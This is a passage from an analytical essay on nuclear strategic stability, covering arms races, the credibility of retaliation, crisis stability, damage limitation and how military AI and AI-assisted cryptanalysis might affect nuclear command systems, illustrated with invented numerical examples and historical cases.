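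Unlike Richardson's equations, this calculation includes a point at which B can stop building. The race continues only if A responds, which depends partly on cost. In the running example, A needs an average of 1.5 more warheads for every truck B buys, because it aims two at each of the three-quarters of trucks it can find. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, proposed that adding to a missile defence should cost so little that the other side has no incentive to build more weapons to overcome it. The same test can be applied here. The OTA thought that where the cost comparison was unclear, two states might go through many expensive rounds of building before they saw that neither could gain an advantage.

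Instead of buying more warheads, B can raise the share of its force that would survive an attack. It could hide missiles on submarines or among decoys, spread them across more sites, or divide its warheads among different kinds of forces. The OTA explained how having both bombers and land-based missiles protected the United States. If Soviet warheads were timed to hit American bomber bases and missile silos at the same time, many of the bombers would have enough warning to escape. If Soviet submarines hit the bomber bases earlier, the United States could launch its land-based missiles before the warheads aimed at the silos arrived.

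B could also harden its silos. In 1985, engineers hoped to make silos 20 to 25 times harder than existing ones. Finally, B could accept the risks of launch on warning, which would require no new missiles.

Acton's definition of arms-race instability covers improvements to a nuclear force as well as increases in its size, so counting warheads isn't always enough to detect it. A state that moved its missiles from trucks to submarines out of fear would meet the definition even if it kept the same number of warheads.

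### Two meanings of "AI arms race"

The phrase "AI arms race" usually refers to competition in AI itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) uses it this way and argues that leaders see AI as a contest in which the loser loses everything. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads, 16 percent of the American total of 3,700, but few leaders would tolerate having only 16 percent of a rival's AI capability. If that is right, the AI race could be intense while nuclear forces stayed the same size, because a state can fall far behind in warheads and still be able to retaliate.

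The phrase can also mean growth in nuclear forces caused by AI. The two are easy to confuse because they involve the same states and the first might lead to the second.

Altmann and Sauer are mainly concerned with the first. They discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. If one leading state deployed such weapons, they argue, others would probably follow, since much of the technology comes from civilian industry. The laser sensors used in self-driving cars, for example, had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The autonomy is mostly software, which a rival can copy or steal.

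States also feel pressure to keep up with their rivals, because a weapon that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except in fields such as cyber warfare where events move faster than people can react. But he conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to let them. This resembles the chain of responses in the OTA's definition, which Altmann and Sauer quote, though the weapons in their chain are mostly conventional drones.

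Their argument also covers nuclear forces, though more briefly. Swarms of drones could attack missiles, command systems or exposed parts such as antennas and air intakes, and autonomous craft might threaten submarines. Even if an attacker had little confidence in such a strike, the possibility would make nuclear rivals more nervous. To show that this would lead to a nuclear build-up, one would also have to show that the threatened state expected to lose too many of its weapons and responded by buying more. It might instead put nets over its antennas, hide its launchers better or buy swarms of its own. Altmann and Sauer cite the development of nuclear submarines as a case where fear of crisis instability fed an arms race. The example supports the general link, but it also shows a state responding to a threat by making its missiles harder to find.

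### The Soviet build-ups of the 1960s and 1970s

Acton's best historical case is the Soviet Union in 1962. Until then its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been content with a limited long-range nuclear force. Early that year he learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. This seems to have contributed to his decision to send two existing types of missile to Cuba. Fear for the survival of Soviet forces also appears to have been important in his decision that year to authorise a major build-up of long-range weapons.

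American officials had a similar theory of arms races. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, judged that the United States could deter Moscow if it was able to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry in retaliation. His advisers expected the Soviet Union to want a similar ability to retaliate and to react to anything that threatened that ability. Many in Washington concluded from this that Moscow would have no need to build more weapons if the United States did not threaten its ability to retaliate.

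Yost objects that the Soviet Union did not behave this way. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty strictly limited missile defences, which left the American population exposed to Soviet retaliation. Many American officials and experts thought this would remove any reason for Moscow to expand its force of intercontinental missiles, but Moscow expanded it greatly in the 1970s. Former Soviet officers and officials later told interviewers that they had never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal and had thought Soviet superiority more stable than equality. The interviewers also attributed much of the build-up to bureaucracies and powerful individuals. Nikolay Detinov, a former Soviet official, suggested that the treaty had helped the build-up because Moscow no longer had to compete in offensive and defensive weapons at once.

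Acton replies that the theory never claimed fear was the only reason states build weapons. A secure second strike was necessary for the Soviet build-up to end, but not sufficient. He thinks a fairer test is whether states start building when they fear for their forces, and the events of 1962 suggest that they do.

This is a good defence of the definition, but it gives up the theory's promise, important to many American officials, of some assurance that Moscow would match their restraint. Acton's test also needs to include states that were afraid but built little. In October 1969 China's defence minister put its nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet attack, yet China's arsenal remained a small fraction of either superpower's for the rest of the century.

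Yost's case is not clear-cut either. American missiles became steadily more accurate in the 1970s and most Soviet warheads were on land-based missiles, so fear may have contributed to the later build-up as well. The Soviet record suggests that if AI created a new threat to a state's missiles, it could start a build-up that would continue after the threat had gone.

### Nuclear forces in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes yearly estimates of the world's nuclear forces, warned in June 2025 that a dangerous new nuclear arms race was emerging (SIPRI, 2025). A year later, it found that states were relying more on nuclear weapons, reversing decades of efforts to reduce their numbers and role (SIPRI, 2026). Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026) gives SIPRI's estimate for January 2026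 as 12,187 warheads, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles. All nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their forces.

China's arsenal grew faster than any other, from about 600 warheads to 620 in a year, according to Al Jazeera's *Nuclear risks rise as powers expand and modernise arsenals* (2026). The United States and Russia still held 83 percent of the warheads available for military use. The world total had been falling since the Cold War ended because those two countries were dismantling old warheads. SIPRI expected the total to start rising because the two were dismantling warheads more slowly while states were deploying new weapons faster.

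New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Both could now deploy more without building new missiles. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026) reports that a Russian increase would come mainly from missiles modernised to carry more warheads each. The United States could load more warheads onto its existing launchers, bring empty launchers back into use, and add new non-strategic weapons. Such forecasts can be wrong. In 2020 the United States predicted a large increase in Russia's non-strategic warheads that has still not happened.

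American advocates of these steps say China's new deployments make them necessary. If the United States takes the steps and China responds by building more, the race will be unstable by the OTA's definition. It will be unstable by Acton's definition only if either government is acting out of fear of a first strike.

Smith notes that in Richardson's model, adding a third state can also make an arms race unstable, even if each pair of states would be stable alone. Suppose each state eventually adds 0.6 of a warhead for every warhead a rival adds. If there are two states and one adds a warhead, the other adds 0.6 and the first responds with 0.36, so the additions shrink and the race settles. If there are three states and each adds a warhead, each then adds 1.2 in response to its two rivals, and the arsenals keep growing.

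It is much harder to show that fear of AI is behind any of this growth. Acton wrote in 2013 that concern about survivability might be an important motive for China's build-up, but that nobody outside could weigh it against bureaucratic motives. He also noted that potential US adversaries were worried about precise conventional weapons and missile defences. Fear for the survival of its missiles could therefore explain much of China's build-up without AI. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presents China's build-up and the advance of military AI as separate trends that make the subject urgent, without making one the cause of the other.

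Planning documents that named AI tracking as a reason to buy more missiles would be strong evidence of a link between the two. So would a rush to buy decoys soon after a rival showed that its software could find mobile launchers. Putting more warheads on each missile would be weaker evidence, because it would help a state retaliate whether it expected to lose missiles on the ground or warheads to missile defences.

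## Deterrence stability: whether the threat of retaliation stays credible

A state that buys missiles because it fears a first strike is trying to keep its threat of retaliation credible. Deterrence stability concerns whether the state succeeds, but authors use the term differently, so two who agree that AI weakens it may mean different things.

Acton suggests "deterrence stability" as another name for strategic stability as a whole. He would call a deterrence relationship stable if neither side has a reason to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. He treats the effectiveness of deterrence as a separate matter, which governments have to weigh along with cost and alliance politics. *Shifting sands of strategic stability* (van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs 2022), published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank,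 uses the term for one half of strategic stability. It defines deterrence as stable when both adversaries remain confident that they could retaliate after a first strike. The other half, crisis stability, holds when each side believes it could still retaliate even if it did not respond at once.

Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, uses "deterrence stability" more broadly. Her policy brief covers threats to hidden missiles, interference with NC3, hurried decisions and exaggerated ideas of what a rival's AI can do. It also switches freely between that term and "crisis instability".

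Limiting the term "deterrence stability" to the credibility of retaliation separates two problems that Sethi would count under it. AI might speed up a crisis so that a leader has four minutes to decide instead of ten, which could cause a war by mistake. It might also help an enemy silence the transmitters that carry the leader's orders, which could persuade the enemy that it can attack and escape punishment. Spare transmitters could help with the second problem, but they would not give the leader more time.

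### What a credible threat needs

Retaliation is harder than it looks from a count of warheads. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) lists six requirements for any second-strike force. It has to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past its defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

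A shorter version has three factors. Let s be the chance that enough weapons survive, c the chance that an order would then reach them, and w the chance that leaders would be willing to give it. Wohlstetter's last three hurdles affect how much damage the retaliation does. The chance of retaliation is

r = s × c × w.

Now suppose A is thinking of attacking B purely for what it could win. If G is the value of the gain and D the damage from retaliation, the threat deters A when

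r × D > G, that is, when r > G/D.

In the running example, let each factor be 0.9, so that r is about 0.73. If A would gain 50 and retaliation would cost it 100, A expects to lose 73 in order to win 50, and it stays at home. Any chance of retaliation above 0.5 would deter it. (These invented numbers are separate from the earlier costs of going first and second, because here A has no fear that B will attack.)

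If two of the factors stayed at 0.9, the third could fall to about 0.62 before the attack became worthwhile. If all three fell together, a drop to 0.79 would be enough. An official who checked each factor separately might not be alarmed by a drop from 0.9 to 0.79 and might miss the combined effect.

B may still be able to deter A with fewer weapons than it wants. Suppose the 10 missiles B had left after A acquired its software would do damage of 70. If A could be sure exactly 10 would survive, its expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 70, or about 57, which is still more than A stands to gain.

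Whether A is deterred depends on A's estimate of these chances, not B's. The Hague Centre's definition misses this because it depends on each side's confidence in its own forces. If A secretly found a way to block B's launch orders, B would remain confident, but A would no longer believe the threat and would be more willing to attack. If B wrongly suspected that A had done so, B would lose confidence and might fire early out of fear, even though A still expected retaliation.

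*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* gives a different set of conditions for credible deterrence. Both sides must be rational, and the adversary must believe in the defender's capacity and resolve and must receive and understand the threat. Capacity and resolve correspond roughly to s, c and w. The other two conditions must hold before anyone would compare r × D with G. The article concludes that existing theories of deterrence do not apply once AI is involved. That is a strong conclusion, given that the article also describes its discussion as largely speculative, since nobody has yet seen how AI affects deterrence in a real crisis.

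### Attacking for gain and attacking from fear

Deterrence fails when a state attacks because it expects to gain, whereas crisis stability fails when a state attacks out of fear. A more certain threat of retaliation could stop a government that wants territory, but it does much less to stop one that thinks nuclear war is coming anyway, because that government expects terrible damage whatever it does.

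Suppose B keeps all its missiles in silos and A could destroy nearly all of them. If B planned to wait out an attack, the chance of enough missiles surviving to retaliate might be 0.1, and A could take what it wants at little risk. B therefore adopts launch on warning. Its missiles would now probably be launched before A's warheads arrived, so its threat of retaliation is credible again. But B's leaders have only minutes to judge a warning, and they know they would lose almost all their missiles if they waited and the attack was real, so a false alarm could start a war.

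Deterrence can also be weak when crisis stability is strong. Suppose B puts its missiles on submarines that A cannot find, and promises to use them if A invades B's ally. Neither state would gain from a nuclear first strike, so neither has a reason to hurry in a crisis. But A could still destroy B's cities in reply, and A's leaders see only a 0.2 chance that B would accept that for the sake of its ally.

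| B's situation (invented numbers) | Enough weapons available | Order gets through | Leaders give it | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos, B waits out the attack | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Silos, B launches on warning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Submarines, A attacks B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Submarines, A attacks B's ally | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

With a gain of 50 and damage of 100, A would invade the ally. It would not attack B.

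Van Hooft and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in Europe. They argue that the 2018 US nuclear policy gave low-yield nuclear weapons a larger role there because American conventional forces no longer tied the United States closely enough to Europe's defence. They would prefer European states to build conventional forces that could stop a Russian attack from succeeding. In the formula, this lowers G but does not change w. If stronger defences cut A's expected gain from 50 to 15, even a 0.19 chance of retaliation would be enough to deter A.

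Leaders' resolve may not be the only thing that determines w, either. According to Acton, many strategists think nuclear threats are credible because of the "threat that leaves something to chance", the possibility that a smaller war escalates to nuclear use without anyone intending it. A might then hesitate to invade B's ally even if it was sure that B's leaders would prefer to do nothing. AI could also change w if a state built a system to launch without a new human decision. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) considers how AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

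A preventive attack is harder to classify. A state might strike now because it expects its rival to be much stronger in five years, even if it does not think the rival is about to attack. The state acts from fear, but because no attack is imminent, its decision depends on what a strike could achieve and how much damage retaliation would do. A preventive attack is therefore a failure of deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, discusses a scenario in which a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI creates an opportunity for a disarming preventive strike. Lonergan presents the scenario as an example of the hype about military AI. Whatever its likelihood, better hotlines and slower decisions would do little to prevent such a strike, because it would not result from a mistaken belief that an attack was coming.

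### Whether the order gets through

To retaliate, a state has to learn that it has been attacked and reach a leader with the authority to respond. The leader's order then has to reach crews over communication links that still work, and the crews have to be able to recognise it as genuine.

An enemy could interfere at any of these points. Van Hooft and colleagues list cyberattacks that would stop missiles before launch, and others that would manipulate data to disrupt command or cut it off from its forces. They also mention anti-satellite weapons, which could destroy sensors and communications at the start of a first strike.

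The usual protection is to have several links. If B has two that fail independently, each with a 0.7 chance of working after an attack, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91. But suppose both run the same software, and A has a 0.3 chance of finding a flaw that disables them together. Then c drops to 0.7 × 0.91, or about 0.64, and the chance of retaliation falls from about 0.73 to 0.52, barely enough to deter A. Bombs and jammers usually have to defeat links one at a time, but a software flaw may disable several at once. AI that is good at finding flaws could therefore matter more to NC3 than the number of links would suggest.

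It is unclear how good AI would have to be at hacking to undermine the threat of retaliation. In 2022 van Hooft and colleagues judged that offensive cyber capabilities were spreading faster than any of the other nine technologies they assessed, but were hard to put in place against important military targets. AI has since made hacking easier. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including several leading AI developers, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies were worried about places such as hospitals and water treatment plants. Their warning is good evidence that skilled hacking is becoming easier, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could enter a closed military network and remain there unnoticed until the day of a war.

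An intruder could also corrupt the data sent over the links while leaving them working. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which drew on interviews and a tabletop exercise, found that poisoned data could lead to paralysis or inadvertent escalation. Paralysis weakens deterrence by making retaliation less likely, while escalation is a failure of crisis stability. The same intrusion could cause either, depending on whether leaders froze or panicked when they saw the false data. Even an intruder who only wanted to spy could cause panic, since the victim may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack.

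Encryption hides messages and helps crews check that an order is genuine. Sethi argues that "AI advances in quantum computing" could break the encryption that protects NC3. This would endanger both of NC3's tasks: delivering genuine launch orders (positive control) and preventing any other launch (negative control). An enemy might intercept messages or send false ones to disrupt the system.

To stop an order, an enemy that had broken B's codes would still have to jam it or contradict it, perhaps with a forged instruction to stand down. Crews who know that forgeries are possible might also hesitate over a real order. Reading B's messages could reveal where its missiles are, but that would lower s, not c. A forged launch order could start a war even if B's ability to retaliate was fully intact.

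In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found mathematical flaws in some of the methods that keep the internet secure. The flaws do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Their statement does not mention nuclear weapons or NC3, and they have restricted access to the findings, so outsiders cannot work out whether any nuclear system relies on the affected methods. The announcement shows that AI can help find serious flaws in widely used cryptography, but it neither confirms nor refutes Sethi's claim about quantum computers and nuclear links.

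Three days earlier the NSA (2026), which protects the US government's most sensitive communications, had advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption, and three government bodies said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Otto also reports separate research by Anthropic that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards but offers no practical way to break them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks that did not affect any system in use: one on HAWK, a post-quantum method for proving who sent a message, and one on a simplified version of the most widely used cipher of its kind.

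Finding such flaws early can give defenders time to replace a method before an enemy exploits it. Replacing it may take a long time. The NSA's advice includes deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can patch, and the US government's deadline for completing the change is 2030. If a state's command system changed more slowly than its rival's codebreaking improved, c would fall even if every missile and transmitter were intact.

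Nobody can give c a reliable value. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that no model or simulation can capture an entire nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but not sufficient. Secrecy makes outside estimates even harder. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both the United States and China as opaque about AI's role in NC3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its systems for dangers of this kind. B could learn from such a review what to repair, but would have good reason to keep the results from A until it had made the repairs.

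### How much certainty deterrence needs

Sethi thinks deterrence is partly protected from the effects of AI because, however much AI improves a first strike, the attacker can never be certain that it will completely disarm or paralyse the enemy. The remaining possibility of retaliation preserves the basis of deterrence.

Her argument is strong when the damage from retaliation would be far greater than the gain from attacking. If the damage to A were 1,000 instead of 100, even a 6 percent chance of retaliation would outweigh a gain of 50. Some leaders would be more cautious than this, since they may give the risk of losing several cities more weight than the average damage suggests. But a state that expects a disaster if it does nothing has more to gain from attacking. If A valued the gain at 500, a 6 percent chance of retaliation would be far too low to deter it.

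A chance of retaliation can also be too small to deter. The journalist Richard Rovere argued in the 1950s that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads on missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the bombs would deter only if they were likely to arrive. Even with the bombers at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, he put each one's chance of surviving at about one in a million. The chance that at least one survived would then be about one in 100,000. An attacker could not be certain of destroying all ten, but if retaliation would do damage of 1,000, the expected loss would be only 0.01. Sethi's argument therefore holds only if the chance of retaliation is large enough to worry an attacker, and she limits it to states with reasonably secure second-strike forces.

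Wohlstetter also warned against confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. American uncertainty about the accuracy of Soviet missiles would not deter Moscow, which knew how accurate they were. An attacker can also study the defender's weak points over time and choose when to strike. Suppose B's chance of retaliating is 0.8 on most days but 0.4 on one day a month, when a submarine is in port and a satellite is out of service. The average is close to 0.8, but A faces only a 0.4 chance of retaliation if it can identify that day and attack then. Software that watches B's forces continuously would make the day easier to identify.

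A cyberattack on NC3 leaves more of the uncertainty with the attacker. A cannot fully test its method on B's system without risking revealing it, and B might fix the flaw by accident in a routine update. Say the attack would cut c from 0.9 to 0.1 if it worked and do nothing if it failed. With a gain of 50 and damage of 100, A would strike if it thought the method had a little more than a one-in-three chance of working. With damage of 1,000, A would hold back even if it was sure the method would work, because an 8 percent chance of retaliation would remain.

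Those calculations assume that A judges its own tools correctly. Sethi fears that states may put too much faith in an AI-assisted first strike and miscalculate badly. If A believed that its attack would reduce c to zero when the true figure was 0.1, it would expect no retaliation and could start a war that it would have avoided with an accurate estimate.

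## How the three kinds of stability are linked and where they conflict

Acton treats crisis and arms-race instability as one phenomenon on different timescales, because how a state responds to the fear of a first strike depends partly on how much time it has. He starts from the premise that going first can bring a real advantage when one side's weapons can destroy the other's. A state that considers its forces vulnerable will therefore fear that its opponent might strike first in a crisis. It can respond by changing its "force posture", which for Acton includes firing its weapons as well as moving them or buying more. For example, if a state learns that its opponent may be able to block its launch orders, it can fire at the first sign of an attack, send its missiles out of their garrisons, or spend years building a better command system.

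The Soviet Union around 1962 illustrates each timescale. A frightened state can use its weapons within minutes or hours, and Soviet war plans of the 1960s called for this if an American attack seemed imminent. It can put its forces on alert within hours or days. Declassified American documents indicate that Moscow did so on 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, although most accounts assume it did not. A state can move existing weapons within months, as Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. It can build new ones over several years, and Khrushchev authorised a large build-up that same year.

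If the four responses share a cause, a state that makes its forces harder to destroy weakens the case for all of them. Acton says such forces did more than anything else to keep Cold War crises stable. But if a state bought missile submarines because it feared a first strike, its reason for buying them would count as instability under his definition, even though the submarines made the next crisis safer. The definition helps identify when fear is driving a state's decisions, but analysts still have to consider crises and arms races separately to judge whether a decision helps.

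### Quick fixes and slow ones

In the early 1950s Wohlstetter led a RAND study of American bomber bases. The plan for war was to fly many bombers to overseas bases within Soviet range, where crews would park them close together near the fuel tanks. Wohlstetter estimated that a Soviet attack with 120 40-kiloton bombs could have destroyed at least three-quarters of the B-47 bombers sent there (Michael Gerson's chapter in *Strategic Stability*, Colby and Gerson, 2013). Senior officials accepted that the bombers were vulnerable, but protecting them would take years and a lot of money. In the meantime, the plan was to watch for signs of a Soviet attack and launch first. President Eisenhower reasoned that bombers left on the ground might never take off, and that he could recall them once they were in the air.

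Pre-emption was quick and cheap, but a misread sign of attack could have started a war. In his foreword to the same book, Schelling lists the slower remedies. The United States kept some bombers in the air at all times. It also replaced early missiles, which could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, with missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, which a president did not have to launch in a hurry. Acton thinks it unlikely that the United States ever gave up the option of pre-emption, so that option may have outlasted the problem it was meant to solve.

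Anyone who judges stability by counting weapons could miss this kind of substitution. In the running example, A's software leaves B with only 10 missiles after a first strike. B could buy 40 more trucks, which would give A a reason to build more warheads. Or B could adopt launch on warning, which would give A no new targets but would make every false alarm more dangerous. Suppose launch on warning carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year (another invented number). If B relies on this policy for five years while building the trucks, the total risk is about 0.5 percent. If B never builds them and relies on the policy for 30 years, the risk is about 3 percent, even with no growth in either arsenal.

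A measure meant to calm a crisis can also make forces easier to destroy. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air, so that each could see the other was not preparing an attack. Moscow refused, partly on the grounds that a state could use the information to plan a surprise attack. This objection would have been serious for bombers parked in the open, but less so for weapons that could move after being photographed or survive a near miss.

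### More missiles, fewer missiles

Arms races can make surprise attacks less attractive. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined a state that can deter an attack only if about 100 of its missiles would survive it. Each attacking missile has a 50-50 chance of destroying its target. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker has to destroy half of them, which takes one shot at each, or about 200 missiles. If it has 400, the attacker has to destroy three-quarters, which takes two shots at each, or about 800 missiles. In general, the attacker needs roughly N × log₂(N/100) missiles against a force of N.

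| Missiles under attack | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles needed, firing blind | Missiles needed if the attacker can see which targets are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 3/4 | 800 | 600 |
| 800 | 7/8 | 2,400 | 1,400 |

The third column grows faster than the first, so if both sides build up, each finds it harder to disarm the other. Cheating on a treaty also becomes harder, because a state would have to hide far more missiles to gain a decisive lead. Neither side has to panic if it falls a little behind.

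Schelling assumed that the attacker fires everything at once or cannot tell which targets it has already hit. The last column, which is not his, drops that assumption. An attacker that can reserve its later shots for surviving missiles never needs more than two shots per enemy missile, however large the forces are. The number of warheads on each missile also matters. If both sides had 800 missiles with four warheads each, either could fire 3,200 warheads, more than enough to disarm the other even under Schelling's assumption.

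Schelling thought that with large forces, an attacker might need to outnumber its victim by 10 to 1 instead of 2 or 3 to 1. If each attacking missile had a 50% chance of success, the 10-to-1 ratio would apply only if the victim had about 102,000 missiles. If the chance were 20%, the victim would need about 930. His argument is therefore much stronger for inaccurate missiles than for accurate ones. He called the model greatly simplified and too specialised to make a strong case for arms races over disarmament.

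Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argued that arms control could mean improving some weapons instead of removing them. He thought rivals should make their ability to retaliate more secure and less prone to accidents, if necessary by cooperating.

Kent and colleagues similarly found in 1988 that merely reducing American and Soviet forces would do little for first-strike stability and might harm it, because the types of weapon and how each side deployed them mattered more than the totals. They recommended combining cuts with better basing.

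In the running example, before A has its software, it can find one in ten of B's trucks, and 36 of B's 100 missiles would survive a first strike. Suppose a treaty halves both arsenals, leaving A with 100 warheads and B with 50 missiles. How many of B's missiles would survive then depends on which ones it cuts. If B halves both its silos and its trucks, 18 missiles would survive, just below the 20 it needs. If it scraps its trucks and keeps 50 silos, A has exactly enough warheads to destroy them all. If it keeps all 40 trucks and only 10 silos, 36 missiles would survive, the same as before the treaty.

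### The argument over damage limitation

Some strategists want an opponent to fear a first strike. In Acton's account of the Cold War debate, advocates of damage limitation accepted what they thought was a small increase in the chance that the Soviet Union would pre-empt. In return, they expected it to be much less likely to start a conventional war in Europe, in which the United States might have had to use nuclear weapons.

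A later version of the debate, in an exchange of letters by Green, Long and colleagues (2017), concerns China. Brendan Green and Austin Long describe a crisis between nuclear states as a competition in taking risks. Every step carries some chance of a catastrophic exchange that neither side fully controls, and the state more willing to bear that chance has the advantage. If the United States could destroy enough Chinese missiles to survive as a functioning society, and China could not do the same, Washington could accept more risk. Beijing would know this and might avoid the confrontation, even if the US capability were not certain to work. In the same exchange, Matthew Kroenig argues that any reduction in damage is valuable, since any president would want to save as much of the country as possible.

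Glaser and Fetter (2016), whose article prompted the letters, think the benefits of damage limitation are too small, because China could still kill tens of millions of Americans after a US attack on its forces. They also expect American and Japanese conventional forces to deter a large attack on Japan without help from damage limitation, although they treat Taiwan as an exception. They weigh these benefits against the pressure on both sides to act quickly in a crisis, the cost of an arms race, and the risk that China would use a few nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them.

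Green and Long see a contradiction here, because if American threats of limited retaliation already deter China from using a few weapons, fear for its forces should not make China use them early. Glaser and Fetter reply that these threats would probably deter China, but not in every case. If China were fighting over something it considered vital, it might be willing to use nuclear weapons anyway, and fear of losing them could make it do so before the two sides had a chance to end the war.

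Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a conventional war over ten years is 10 percent, and that such a war would have a 10 percent chance of turning nuclear. The overall chance of nuclear war is then 1 percent. If damage limitation raises the second figure to 15 percent, it has to cut the chance of conventional war to about 6.7 percent to keep the nuclear risk the same. Suppose also that half of these wars would grow out of small incidents that nobody expected to escalate, a danger that Glaser and Fetter emphasise. Fear of nuclear war would not prevent those incidents, so damage limitation would have to prevent two-thirds of the deliberate wars to keep the nuclear risk at 1 percent.

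Advocates could fairly add that preventing a conventional war is worthwhile in itself and that a nuclear war might kill fewer people. Glaser and Fetter accept much of the other side's logic and say they disagree mainly about the size of the effects, on which nobody has good evidence.

The growth of China's forces has made damage limitation harder. In 2016 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities. Its arsenal has since passed 600 warheads, though not all of them could reach the United States. Acton argues in War on the Rocks that Chinese and Russian forces are now survivable enough that pre-emptive strikes would not meaningfully limit the damage. If he is right, the United States could face the drawbacks of damage limitation without getting the protection, because Chinese leaders might still fear an attack that American planners knew would fail.

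Damage limitation also encourages arms races. The Arms Control Association's *Rebuttals to Common Arguments for Deploying More U.S. Strategic Warheads* explains that a damage-limitation strategy ties the number of American weapons to the number of enemy targets. The United States could loosen this link with conventional strikes, attacks on command systems, more lethal missiles or missile defences. But China would have reason to respond to any of these, since they too threaten its ability to retaliate. A small missile defence may be an exception. Kent and Thaler thought that the superpowers could protect themselves against accidental launches and attacks by third countries without undermining first-strike stability, although the first phase of the planned American system seemed to go beyond that.

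A January workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described damage limitation as still part of American deterrence strategy, but that may be changing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Elbridge Colby, who is leading the Pentagon's review, reportedly wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation and create more options for regional nuclear war. A May 2026 article in War on the Rocks favours reducing the emphasis on damage limitation because this would avoid intensifying an arms race for which the United States is poorly prepared. The Arms Control Association would welcome an end to damage limitation but opposes the regional options because nobody could be sure that a small nuclear exchange would stay small.

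The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, supports more regional nuclear weapons. It argues that they would make American threats of limited nuclear use more credible and so make adversaries more reluctant to start a war. It compares this to an effect that the political scientist Vipin Narang attributed to damage limitation, in which instability at the nuclear level discourages aggression below that level. The Pentagon could therefore abandon damage limitation and still accept more nuclear risk in the hope of preventing conventional wars.

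### The stability–instability paradox

In 1961 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what is now called the stability–instability paradox. If neither side can disarm the other with a nuclear first strike, both may feel freer to fight smaller wars. Snyder thought they might even feel freer to use a few nuclear weapons. Two states could therefore have no reason to strike first, no reason to build more missiles and no doubts about retaliation, and fight more often as a result. Schelling recalled in his 2013 foreword that some analysts had worried about "too much stability" because it might let the Soviet Union invade Western Europe without facing an American nuclear response.

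*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) distinguishes this claim from two others that sometimes share its name. One is that wars become more common when nuclear states enlarge their arsenals, and the other is that wars become more common when states first acquire nuclear weapons. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, fighting between India and Pakistan after both had nuclear weapons does not show that they would have fought more if their forces had been harder to destroy.

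*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) contrasts two explanations of why a nuclear stalemate might lead to small wars. In the "red-line" model, both sides fear nuclear war so much that they keep any conflict below that level. The chance of escalation is therefore close to zero, and the number of small wars hardly affects the nuclear risk. In the "brinkmanship" model, a small war always carries some risk of nuclear war, and states exploit this risk to win concessions. With the earlier invented numbers, if a stalemate halved the chance that a war would turn nuclear but doubled the number of wars, the overall nuclear risk would still be 1 percent.

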